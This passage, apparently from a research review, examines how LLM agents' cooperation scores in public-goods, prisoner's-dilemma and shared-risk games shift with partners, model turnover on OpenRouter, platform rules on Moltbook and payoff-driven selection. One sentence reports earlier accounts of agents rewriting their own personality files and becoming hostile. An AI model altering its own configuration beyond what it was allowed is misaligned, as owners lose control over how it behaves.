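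In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, new partners can change the agent's own choices. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models cooperated with one another in every round but defected when paired with a small model that defected first. Their lower cooperation rate with the small model was a sensible response to a partner that would otherwise have exploited them.

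### Which model spreads when agents copy high earners

Huynh and colleagues used the same payoffs to calculate which of the five models would become most common if agents copied others who earned more. The pot and the lottery are the same for every member of a group, so an agent that contributes less than its groupmates earns more than they do.

In a population of six, which is a single group, this favours Qwen3-235B. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally likely to take over. In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, the calculation still favours Qwen3-235B at p = 0.1 but favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The switch to Gemini happens at a population of seven or eight. One reason is that agents now also compare themselves with agents in other groups. A Qwen agent still earns more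 than its groupmates, but it makes its group more likely to fail, and agents in other groups may earn more.

The winners stay the same under stronger selection and in still larger populations, but change under weak selection or when one of the candidate models is left out. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and enlarged the population from which they drew the members. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) enlarged the groups themselves, so its finding that imitation led larger groups to selfish play and low payoffs in all three games tested does not necessarily contradict this result. If the calculation carries over to real platforms, a small closed pool of agents and a large open market could develop different partner mixes even if they started with the same models.

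All these results come from one game, played in English ten times per condition, with one model per provider. The standard prompt also hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hint barely changed the averages of three models but raised Qwen3-235B's from 18.4 to 34.7, so the standard prompt may explain why that model tended to stop just short of the target.

### Partner effects in other games

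The largest cross-play study of 2026 covers many more games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and had 16 of the models play one another. For the games classed as cooperation games, he reports a small partner profile of each model, consisting of how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected.

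| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

If partners defected 20 percentage points more often and each model kept reacting to the last move as before, Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate would fall by about 18 points and GPT-5 Nano's by 0.2. Llama 3.3 70B's would rise by 1.6 points because it cooperates more often after a defection. Affonso did not test this scenario, but the calculation shows how differently the same change in partners could affect different models.

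Affonso's overall ranking also has this problem, because it compares models that played different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first, with a cooperation rate of 71.5%, and GPT-5 Nano ranks last, with 1.5%. The nine frontier models, including Opus, played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. This difference could explain part of Opus's lead over the smaller Claude Haiku models, which scored about 40%, but not the low score of GPT-5 Nano, which hardly cooperates with anyone. Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with a model's capacity, but an agent that reciprocates will also score higher in a pool with fewer defectors.

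New partners can raise cooperation as well as lower it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a five-player public goods game and counted an agent as cooperating in any round in which it contributed something. Groups made up only of Qwen Plus never contributed when they could not communicate and had no manager. A Qwen Plus agent among four agents from other model families contributed in every round, but the mixed groups could also exchange messages and elect a manager with the power to punish, so the difference cannot be attributed to the partners alone.

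A fairer comparison changes only the partners, with messages allowed and no manager in either case. Groups made up entirely of Qwen Plus agents cooperated 62% of the time. A group of one Qwen Plus and four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents cooperated 99.5% of the time, so the Qwen agent contributed in at least 97.5% of its rounds. The effect has limits, since in mixed groups with both Qwen Plus and Grok 3 but no manager, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the end.

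These figures need some caution because Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials per condition and do not estimate the variation between trials. They also ran one condition, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with neither messages nor a manager, in two separate experiments. The cooperation rate was 96% in one and 55.5% in the other. A difference between two groups of partners would have to be very large to be distinguishable from variation of that size.

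### Unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar settings

The contest run by Smith and colleagues came closer to deployment, where an agent meets partners its developers have never seen. All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could write only the code around it, so differences between agents came from their design, not the strength of the model.

During the practice phase, teams tested their agents against cooperative players written by the organisers. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios and new players, including some uncooperative ones. Both phases included resident and visitor scenarios.

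The evidence that scores fell is the participants' own reports of higher scores in practice, since the average score of 0.426 does not by itself show a decline. Even if we accept those reports, we can't attribute the drop to the new partners, because the organisers also changed the time and place of the stories and the number of players. To isolate the effect of the partners, they would have had to run the old scenarios with the new players and the new scenarios with the old players.

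In the final round, the five leading agents and a baseline agent supplied for comparison played one another. The agent that had ranked first in the evaluation finished last of the six, below the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.14. Small disturbances can reorder the five leading agents, because they had been within 26 Elo points of one another, and a 26-point lead gives an expected win rate of only about 54%. The top agent's fall below the baseline is harder to explain this way, because it had started 111 points ahead.

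### Changing what players know about their partners

Some experiments change what players know about their partners, which is easy to confuse with changing the partners themselves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared fixed with shuffled opponents over 100 rounds, using five small open models. People cooperated about half as often when their partners were shuffled. Among the models, Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50%.

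Phi Mini's increase is hard to interpret because shuffling changed several things at once, any of which could have caused it. The prompt included a statement that the model's opponent would change, the model no longer received a history of play with a particular opponent, and the opponent had no memory.

Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both arrangements. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points per round, and the model earned exactly 300 points in each 100-round game, so its opponent must also have cooperated every time. Because the model never faced a defection, we can't infer from its steady score how it would respond to one.

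Labels are another kind of information about partners. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put people in groups of four with one computer-controlled player, which they introduced as either a human or an AI. The 236 participants played a ten-round public goods game with 100 tokens per round and saw only the group's total contribution. The label changed contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. But people did give more when the others had given more in the previous round.

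The computer player's actual behaviour also had little effect on how much people contributed. Some of these players always contributed everything and others nothing, but the average contributions of the people around them largely overlapped. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell from the group total what any one player was doing. The finding may not extend to settings where people can see each partner's choices, or where machines are in the majority. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less.

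Labels also had little effect on language models. Seyedin and colleagues told six models that the other players were people, AI systems, a mixture or of unknown type. For five of the six, cooperation rates varied by less than 5 percentage points across these conditions. However, every group had an elected manager who could punish players, and those five models cooperated at least 96% of the time in every condition. The threat of punishment might have kept an agent contributing even if it would otherwise have cooperated less with machines.

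If these results hold more widely, testers have more reason to worry when an agent's partners start to act differently than when they only change from people to software. Changing only the partners' labels in a test is therefore a poor substitute for using different partners.

### Steady scores from fixed habits

Several of these models would keep roughly the same cooperation score whichever partners they met. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of its partner's last move, and Grok 4.20's average contribution in the shared-risk game stayed between 29.9 and 32.9 units with all three scripted partners in the table. Their scores are therefore easy to predict as long as they keep behaving this way.

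A flat profile is weak evidence about an agent's judgement, though. In the 1,000 games that Huynh and colleagues ran with scripted partners, the models made the most profitable choice 186 times, and in all 186 games that choice was to contribute exactly 20 units, their usual amount. When asked separately whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly all 90 times, but it contributed about the same at low risk as at high risk.

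An agent whose contribution changes little with its partners' behavior can earn less than they do. With partners who gave nothing, Grok 4.20's expected payoff was 14.7 units lower than each partner's. The gap was 3.7 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cut its contribution. A company might prefer Claude in this setting, even though Claude's cooperation score changes more with its partners.

Totals can also vary widely between games even when the average is steady. Grok 4.20 opened by contributing 4 in about half of its games with scripted partners and 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that amount. The first move explained 74% of the variation in its totals. A tester who ran only a few games could get an average near 20 or near 40 with the same partners.

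The habit may also depend on how the game is described. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing the rules, Grok 4.20's average contribution in self-play fell from 35.1 to 20.6 units under one of the two new versions. An agent whose score stays the same with new partners could still behave differently after a platform rewords its instructions.

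## How fast deployed agents, platforms and norms change

The experiments in the previous section deliberately replaced an agent's partners. To judge how soon a cooperation score might lose validity in deployment, we also need to know how fast partners change there. The best public figures cover the models that agents run on, not the agents themselves, so they give only a rough idea of how fast a deployed agent's partners would change.

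### Turnover in model use

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models and publishes each model's usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion of these tokens in *State of AI*. Early in their data, two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, regularly processed over half of the tokens that went to open models, whose weights anyone can download. By late 2025, no open model processed more than about a quarter of those tokens. Chinese open models' weekly share of all tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

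Aubakirova and colleagues date the DeepSeek majority to late 2024, but it probably belongs to the first months of 2025, because R1 came out only on 20 January 2025. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in it. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so it benefits from the impression that everyone switches.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar turnover in figures collected from OpenRouter's website. The ten most-used models of December 2025 had about 60% of tokens that month, about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them existed. These figures give a minimum for D, the fraction of interactions that moves from some partner types to others, because any share that one group of types gains must come from other types. If each model counts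 as a type and each token as an interaction, D was at least about 0.3 from September to December and at least about 0.6 from February to December.

How much a change of partners affects an agent's score depends on how differently the agent treats the old and new partners. In the shared-risk game, four of the five models treated one another about as they treated copies of themselves, so replacing one of the four with another in the market would have barely changed their scores.

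The changes also come in bursts. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model rises rapidly and levels off within weeks. A score measured just before a popular release may therefore go out of date much sooner than one measured a month after it.

The leading models kept changing in 2026. The table lists OpenRouter's four most-used models on four dates. The September row comes from OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The others come from news reports: *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) for March; *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) for October; and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) for November.

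| Data up to | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | MiMo-V2-Pro | Step 3.5 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 6 September | Hy4 preview | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM 5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
| 11 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Step 5 Preview |
| 22 November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | Hy4 flash |

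None of the four March leaders was in the top ten by September. The November leader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, came out on 17 October. Five weeks later it processed 65 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, or about 31%. It is an open model, so the spread of usage across open models that Aubakirova and colleagues saw had reversed within about a year.

If we count the new model as a separate type, D was at least 0.31 over the six weeks from the October row to the November row. But the DoNews trade column *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一* points out that much of the new model's traffic came from users of the previous version. The two versions together went from 24% to 38% of tokens, so if they treat their partners alike, the minimum for D is only 0.14. Choosing between the two figures would require testing whether the versions cooperate alike.

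Growth can change the mix even if no existing user switches. OpenRouter's weekly total rose from 7.18 trillion tokens in November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. If every user from 2025 had carried on as before, their usage would now be 3.4% of the total. An agent in an open market, where newcomers may do most of the dealing, could therefore see nearly as much change as these shares suggest, while a manufacturer that buys from the same suppliers every year could see much less.

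### Why token shares are only a proxy

Token shares don't show which agents meet each other. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's data leave out the model makers' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps. Most of the traffic they include isn't bargaining. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, programming made up nearly half of recent usage. They also warn that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers.

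Token counts also give too much weight to verbose models. If two models each handle half of all negotiations, but one uses 10,000 tokens per negotiation and the other 1,000, the first accounts for 91% of the tokens.

Ranking models by spending gives yet another order. 刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that Claude Opus 5.5 led spending on writing code with 22%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which led in tokens across all tasks, came sixth with 5.2%. Neither ranking measures how often a scored agent deals with each type of counterpart.

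The speed of change also depends on what people use the models for. According to Demirer and colleagues, the lead in programming passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. In trivia and marketing, users had not yet moved to the newest version of their favourite model. If negotiating agents resemble the slower group, the overall figures overstate how fast a purchasing agent's partners change.

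Some old models remain in use for a long time. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found substantial demand for Qwen2.5-72B despite several later Qwen releases. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program people use to run models themselves. The most common model changed quickly at first, but from July 2025 one small model remained the most common, and old versions of Ollama became more prominent later in the year.

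Individual users are less likely to stay with one model. Aubakirova and colleagues single out two groups for their loyalty: people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each group were still using the same model five months later. A deployed agent is therefore likely to meet both new counterparts and some that are well over a year old.

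### New models behind old names

New models appear often but irregularly. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in seven weeks. DeepSeek (2026) lists twelve model releases and updates between 20 January 2025 and 17 October 2026. They came every eight weeks on average, but the gaps ranged from 7 to 144 days, so the average is a poor predictor of the next release date.

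Model makers also retire old models, sometimes with little warning. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek told customers it would send requests for its V4 Pro model to the new V4.1 Flash from 14 September. DeepSeek kept V4 Pro available after users objected. It had given three months' notice before withdrawing two other model names in July. A published retirement date is useful, but it may leave only a few days for testing or turn out to be wrong.

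Redirected requests are a particular problem for anyone who identifies counterparts by model name. A supplier might have set up a negotiator in April 2026 to use "deepseek-v4-flash" and never changed it. The name first called a preview of V4 Flash. On 31 July, DeepSeek replaced the preview with a version that had the same size and structure but new post-training, the training stage that most shapes how a model behaves in conversation. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash. The negotiator would have run on three different models in twenty weeks.

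The same name can refer to different models on the same day. After DeepSeek's July update, Tencent Cloud kept serving the preview as "deepseek-v4-flash" to avoid disrupting its customers, so two suppliers could have reported the same model name while using different versions.

DeepSeek made a similar switch on 17 October, when the name "deepseek-flash" began to point to V4.1 Flash 1017 (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*). Only the weights had changed, but the update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3 (vLLM, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*). The gain shows that an update described as minor can have large effects, although the benchmark tests skill and doesn't show whether the model bargains differently.

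The same model can also appear under different names. DoNews lists three models that first appeared on OpenRouter in 2026 under code names, including "Ox Alpha", which turned out to be GLM 5.3 Flash. Counting each new name as a new partner would count such a model twice and overestimate turnover. Price can also change usage quickly. DoNews reports that weekly tokens for MiniMax M3.1 Flash fell by about 55%, from 13.7 to 6.23 trillion, when the model stopped being free.

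### Changes to prompts, tools and memory

A counterpart can change even if its model stays the same, because its owner may rewrite the prompt, add a tool or let it build up a memory of past dealings. Liang and Xu's negotiations showed how much a prompt can matter, but usage data don't record any of these changes.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different settings on thirteen live agents, which ran for a week on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Some agents differed only in a file describing the agent's personality, others only in the model. The table gives the lowest and highest averages in each group, including the agent with default settings.

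| | Same model, different personality files | Same default file, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per post or comment | 9 to 261 | 92 to 216 |
| Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | 3 to 33 | 11 to 20 |

The personality file made the larger difference on both measures. But Wilson and colleagues chose contrasting personalities, including one instructed to speak rarely, and ran only one agent per setting. The experiment shows how much an owner can change an agent by editing a file, but it didn't measure how much owners' edits usually change their agents.

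Some agents can edit their own personality files. Wilson and colleagues blocked this in their experiment because earlier reports had described agents that rewrote theirs and became hostile. An agent with this permission could change how it treats others even if its owner and its model's maker did nothing.

### A sudden change on Moltbook

A whole population of agents can change abruptly, as happened on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents there from 27 January to 28 February 2026. On 9 February, 96% of the day's posts (356,389) were messages from mbc-20, a protocol for trading crypto tokens. On the other days, trading messages averaged about 36% of posts.

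About 15,000 of the day's posts were unrelated to the protocol, slightly more than the month's daily average of 13,500 for such posts. Ordinary conversation therefore seems to have continued alongside a surge of trading messages. An agent that replied to posts at random would have faced a very different mix from one day to the next, even if the usual participants had stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues also looked for norms. In each of 189 larger communities, they grouped posts by similarity and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. The model found at least one clear pattern in 130 communities (69%). Its judgements agreed almost perfectly with a simple search for the trading messages' fixed format, but such messages are easy to recognise. Agents may also write alike because their owners gave them similar prompts, so a common format is weak evidence of a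 shared expectation about how to behave.

Complaints are better evidence. The trading messages spread to 47 of 160 communities devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the trading in such communities, and about a third (305) were complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the messages without receiving any. The complaints show that some agents disapproved, but not that anyone was penalised or that the traders changed their behaviour in response.

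Another study found more stability. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and averaged these lists for each day. After an initial burst, the daily averages stayed almost the same. But individual posts remained varied, and agents continually took up new phrases and dropped old ones. An average can stay stable despite a lot of turnover, just as a cooperation score can stay the same while harsher and milder partners replace each other in equal measure.

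The two studies probably did not cover the same posts. Li and colleagues describe tens of thousands of posts a day, whereas Feng and colleagues' figures work out to about 371,000 on 9 February. A dataset without most of the trading messages would look more stable.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents respond to feedback. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. But they measured this by the share of an agent's posts that came after that post, which would also be high if the most upvoted post came early. Li and colleagues found that agents barely adapted to votes or to the agents they interacted with. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, for the similar conclusion that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its personality file and much less on social feedback. Their own experiment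 is consistent with this view but doesn't test it, because they varied the files and not the feedback.

If the sceptics are right, norms on such a platform will change mainly when owners edit files, install new models or bring in new agents, which can happen overnight. If feedback matters more, we would expect norms to change gradually as agents learn from one another. These studies measure what agents post, not how they cooperate, and an agent can follow a community's style and still cheat in a trade.

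### When a platform changes its rules

A platform's operator can change conditions for every agent on it at once. Amazon did so in November 2026, when it opened its business software shop to purchasing agents. A seller's agent there may now deal with a purchasing agent instead of a person. How often a person still steps in depends on each buyer's approval settings, which the seller may not know.

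Moltbook changed repeatedly in its first months. Wilson and colleagues report that it gained its own cryptocurrency in late January 2026, had a data breach in February that exposed about 1.5 million access keys, and was bought by Meta in March. Anyone with an agent's key could have acted as that agent, so the breach made names less reliable as evidence of who was behind a post. By May, the platform had over 200,000 agents with human verification. Li and colleagues had counted roughly 2.6 million agents in February, including unverified accounts. If Moltbook admitted only verified agents, the population might shrink to less than a tenth of its February size.

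The prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* shows why such rules matter, starting with how the platform matches partners. In the earlier calculation, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a betrayal was the better strategy because the two players were likely to meet again. If they meet again with probability w after each round, always cooperating earns 2 / (1 − w) points on average, and always defecting earns 3 + w / (1 − w). The two are equal when w is one half. If the platform starts mixing partners more, so that w falls from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperating earns 3.3 points and defecting earns 3.7. Defecting is then the better strategy, even though the partner's strategy hasn't changed.

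A reputation display can restore the incentive to cooperate. Suppose the agent meets a new partner every round, and another round follows with probability 0.8. A share r of partners check its public record and defect if they find a betrayal, while everyone else cooperates. Always cooperating earns 10 points on average. Always defecting earns 3 in the first round and an average of 3 − 2r in each later one, of which there are four on average, for a total of

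3 + 4 × (3 − 2r) = 15 − 8r.

Cooperating is the better choice only if r, the share of partners who check the record, is above 0.625. If a platform moved the record to a less visible page and r fell from 0.7 to 0.6, defecting would become the better choice.

The record is useful only if an agent can't discard it. If a defector can return under a new name after every betrayal, r is effectively zero and always defecting earns 15 points. An identity check that ties all of an owner's accounts together would prevent this. Contracts, which helped a lot in *CoopEval*, change the payoffs directly instead of relying on later partners to punish a betrayal.

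These calculations for matching and reputation describe incentives, which language models don't always follow, as the experiments with shuffled partners and shared risk showed. A scored agent may therefore ignore a new rule while its counterparts adapt to it or their owners replace those that now earn less.

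## How payoffs, imitation and published scores change the population

Owners change the mix of partners that other agents meet when they replace low-earning agents or copy a competitor's setup. Agents also change it by picking up habits from one another, and testers may change it by publishing scores. Unlike the release of a new model, these changes follow from what agents currently earn and do, so their direction is partly predictable.

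### Selection by payoff

Replicator dynamics is a simple model of such selection. Types that earn more than average grow as a share of the population, and types that earn less shrink. In its discrete form, the rule for one step is

new share = old share × payoff / average payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share x of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and pairs meet at random, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, always one point more. The population's average payoff is 1 + x.

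| Step | Share that cooperates | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

If one scored agent joins this population, recognises its partner's type and cooperates only with cooperators, its cooperation rate equals the share of cooperators it meets. Its score drops from 50% to 33% and then to 17% as that share falls, although the agent has not changed.

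The result changes if copies of the scored agent replace the unconditional cooperators, even when the game, the rule and the initial 50% share of defectors stay the same. The defectors now have nobody to exploit and earn 1 point in every match. The copies earn 2 with each other and 1 with defectors, or 1.5 on average at first. Their share rises from 50% to 60%, then 71%, then 80%, and the scored agent's cooperation rate rises with it.

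If all three types are present, the discriminating agents earn more than the defectors exactly when the discriminating agents outnumber the unconditional cooperators. So a tester who knows only that half the population cooperates can't predict the direction of selection.

The speed is even harder to predict than the direction. If every payoff in the first example were 10 points higher, the cooperators' share would fall from 50% to only 48% in the first step, because a one-point difference is smaller relative to an average of 11.5. The rule also doesn't specify how long a step lasts. A step could represent a week on a platform where owners compare earnings daily, or a year where they sign annual contracts.

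### Selection among six models

Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the results of games between six language models. Every combination of models played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's price. The simulated population started with equal shares of each model, and the shares of models that earned more grew over 1,000 steps. The calculation reuses the original payoffs, so it assumes that each model keeps treating every type of partner as it did in those games.

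They did the same calculation for repeated play, for contracts about payments, and for mediation, in which players can let a third party choose for them according to a plan that everyone knows beforehand. The calculation does not work for a fourth family of mechanisms, reputation, because players change partners every round, so a match between two models has no payoff of its own.

The table gives the population's average rescaled payoff (0 if everyone defects, 1 if everyone cooperates).

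| Mechanism | Equal shares of six models | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, mainly by driving out GPT-4o. With any of the other three mechanisms, selection raised payoffs almost to the level of full cooperation. So competition between agents need not make a population less cooperative. The example with discriminating agents suggests that this is because, when agents can respond to a defection or bind each other in advance, those that cooperate with one another can earn more than those that defect.

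These figures are payoffs, which can't always be converted into cooperation rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population's average payoff gives its overall cooperation rate, because each cooperative choice adds exactly one point to the pair's total. This doesn't work in the trust game. Once the first player has entrusted its money, the pair averages 10 points whether the second player shares the returns (10 each) or keeps them all (0 for the first player and 20 for the second).

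A single model's payoff can be a poor measure of how much it cooperates. Under contracts, when all models had equal shares of the population, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.138, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. After selection reduced the share of occasional defectors, Gemini's payoff fell to 0.999 and Claude's rose to 0.798.

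The individual results under repetition show what such a change does to a score:

| Model | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.650 | 0.912 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.627 | 0.972 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.535 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.643 |

(The population's average of 0.992 is higher than any model's own figure because a different model can take over in each dilemma.)

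The payoffs in the first column are all lower than the later payoffs, by 0.08 for Qwen3-30B and by 0.35 for Gemini with reasoning. The first column predicts the models' ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the columns. But these are averages over four games, and the results in a single game can be quite different. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff of the six models and ended with the second-lowest.

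The second column is best read as showing where selection leads if nothing else changes, though new releases would usually interrupt it. The 1,000 steps do not correspond to any particular date, since the number of steps needed depends on the update rule. Tewolde and colleagues used a variant of the rule that multiplies each share by an exponential function of its payoff, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this variant would take about 16 steps to bring the cooperators from 50% to 17%, while the plain rule takes two.

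### When partners change every round

The reputation games come closest to an open market, since each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's past. The average payoff was 0.321 when players saw only their partner's own past rounds, and 0.227 when they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, how those players' earlier partners had behaved, and so on. With a fixed partner, the same models averaged 0.587.

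In theory, a record of past behavior should support cooperation about as well as repeated play does, provided enough players act on it. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models defected in 80% to 100% of cases against a partner who had defected in the last round, as one would expect. Surprisingly, the models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet. If counterparts on a real platform behaved like this, even an honest agent could gain by returning under a new name.

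Agents in these games cooperated more when histories were shorter and when another round was less likely, although a lower chance of another round should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Going by the averages above, an agent tested with fixed partners may meet much less cooperative agents once a platform starts rotating partners, even before any selection occurs.

### Copying strategies over generations

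In replicator dynamics, types spread unchanged. Language models can also pass on strategies in words, and each new agent may reinterpret what it reads. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Agents could see how their peers had recently behaved, and could give up some of their resources so that another agent received more than the donor gave up. Twelve agents played twelve rounds. The six highest earners survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

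Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell among those built on GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so the ranking is of historical interest. But the same selection rule can push different models in opposite directions, which still matters for forecasting the mix of partners an agent will meet.

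Selection may not have caused these trends. A model might make strategies slightly more or less generous each time it rewrites them, and cooperation would then drift even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out. That later study includes a neutral condition without selection to show any drift from rewriting alone. Drift is as much of a problem for a cooperation score as selection, because agents that keep rewriting their instructions could become different partners even without selection.

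Results for a single model also vary with the setting. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted throughout in English, French and Hindi, though its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network. Vallinder and Hughes saw cooperation decline with GPT-4o, but they used a different game and population structure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

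In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulated tournaments, strategies with higher payoffs replaced others without being rewritten. Selection favoured cooperative strategies in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. These tournaments also used a repeated two-player game, in which a strategy can punish a defector directly.

### Hundreds of users who copy one another

Punishing one defector is harder in a large group, because withholding cooperation hurts everyone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three models and told to be either collective or selfish. The model had turned this attitude into a strategy in code. After at least four games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying rose with the other user's relative payoff, but only from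 27% at the largest possible disadvantage to 73% at the largest possible advantage. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

The third game below involves a shared resource that regrows, such as a forest. Payoffs run from 0%, the lowest total the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
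|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then do well enough for others to copy them. If half the users are collective, a random group of four has a 6% chance of being all collective. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero. In Huynh and colleagues' calculation for six-player games, the winner also depended on population size.

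In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to contribute. The pot doubles before the players share it, so each unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. The contributor therefore loses almost twice as much per unit in the larger group. This probably explains some of the difference between 65% and 4%, but the simulation can't separate it from the effect of all-collective groups.

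A tester would also have had trouble guessing which partners to prepare for. In groups of 64, selfish assistants based on GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the shared-risk game. In the shared-resource game, selfish assistants based on Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common type, at 38% of the population.

The share of selfish users also does not translate directly into a cooperation rate, because "selfish" describes the instruction users gave the model, and the resulting strategies still cooperated some of the time. In this version of the shared-risk game, the total payoff is highest when exactly half the players contribute, which is one reason groups of four did fairly well with only 18% collective users.

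### Selecting teams instead of agents

The outcome also depends on whether owners compare single agents or whole teams. The three-player public goods game from *CoopEval* shows the difference. Suppose one team has two contributors, who get 1 point each, and a free-rider, who gets 2. A second team has one contributor, who gets 0.5, and two free-riders, who get 1.5 each. Half of the six agents contribute.

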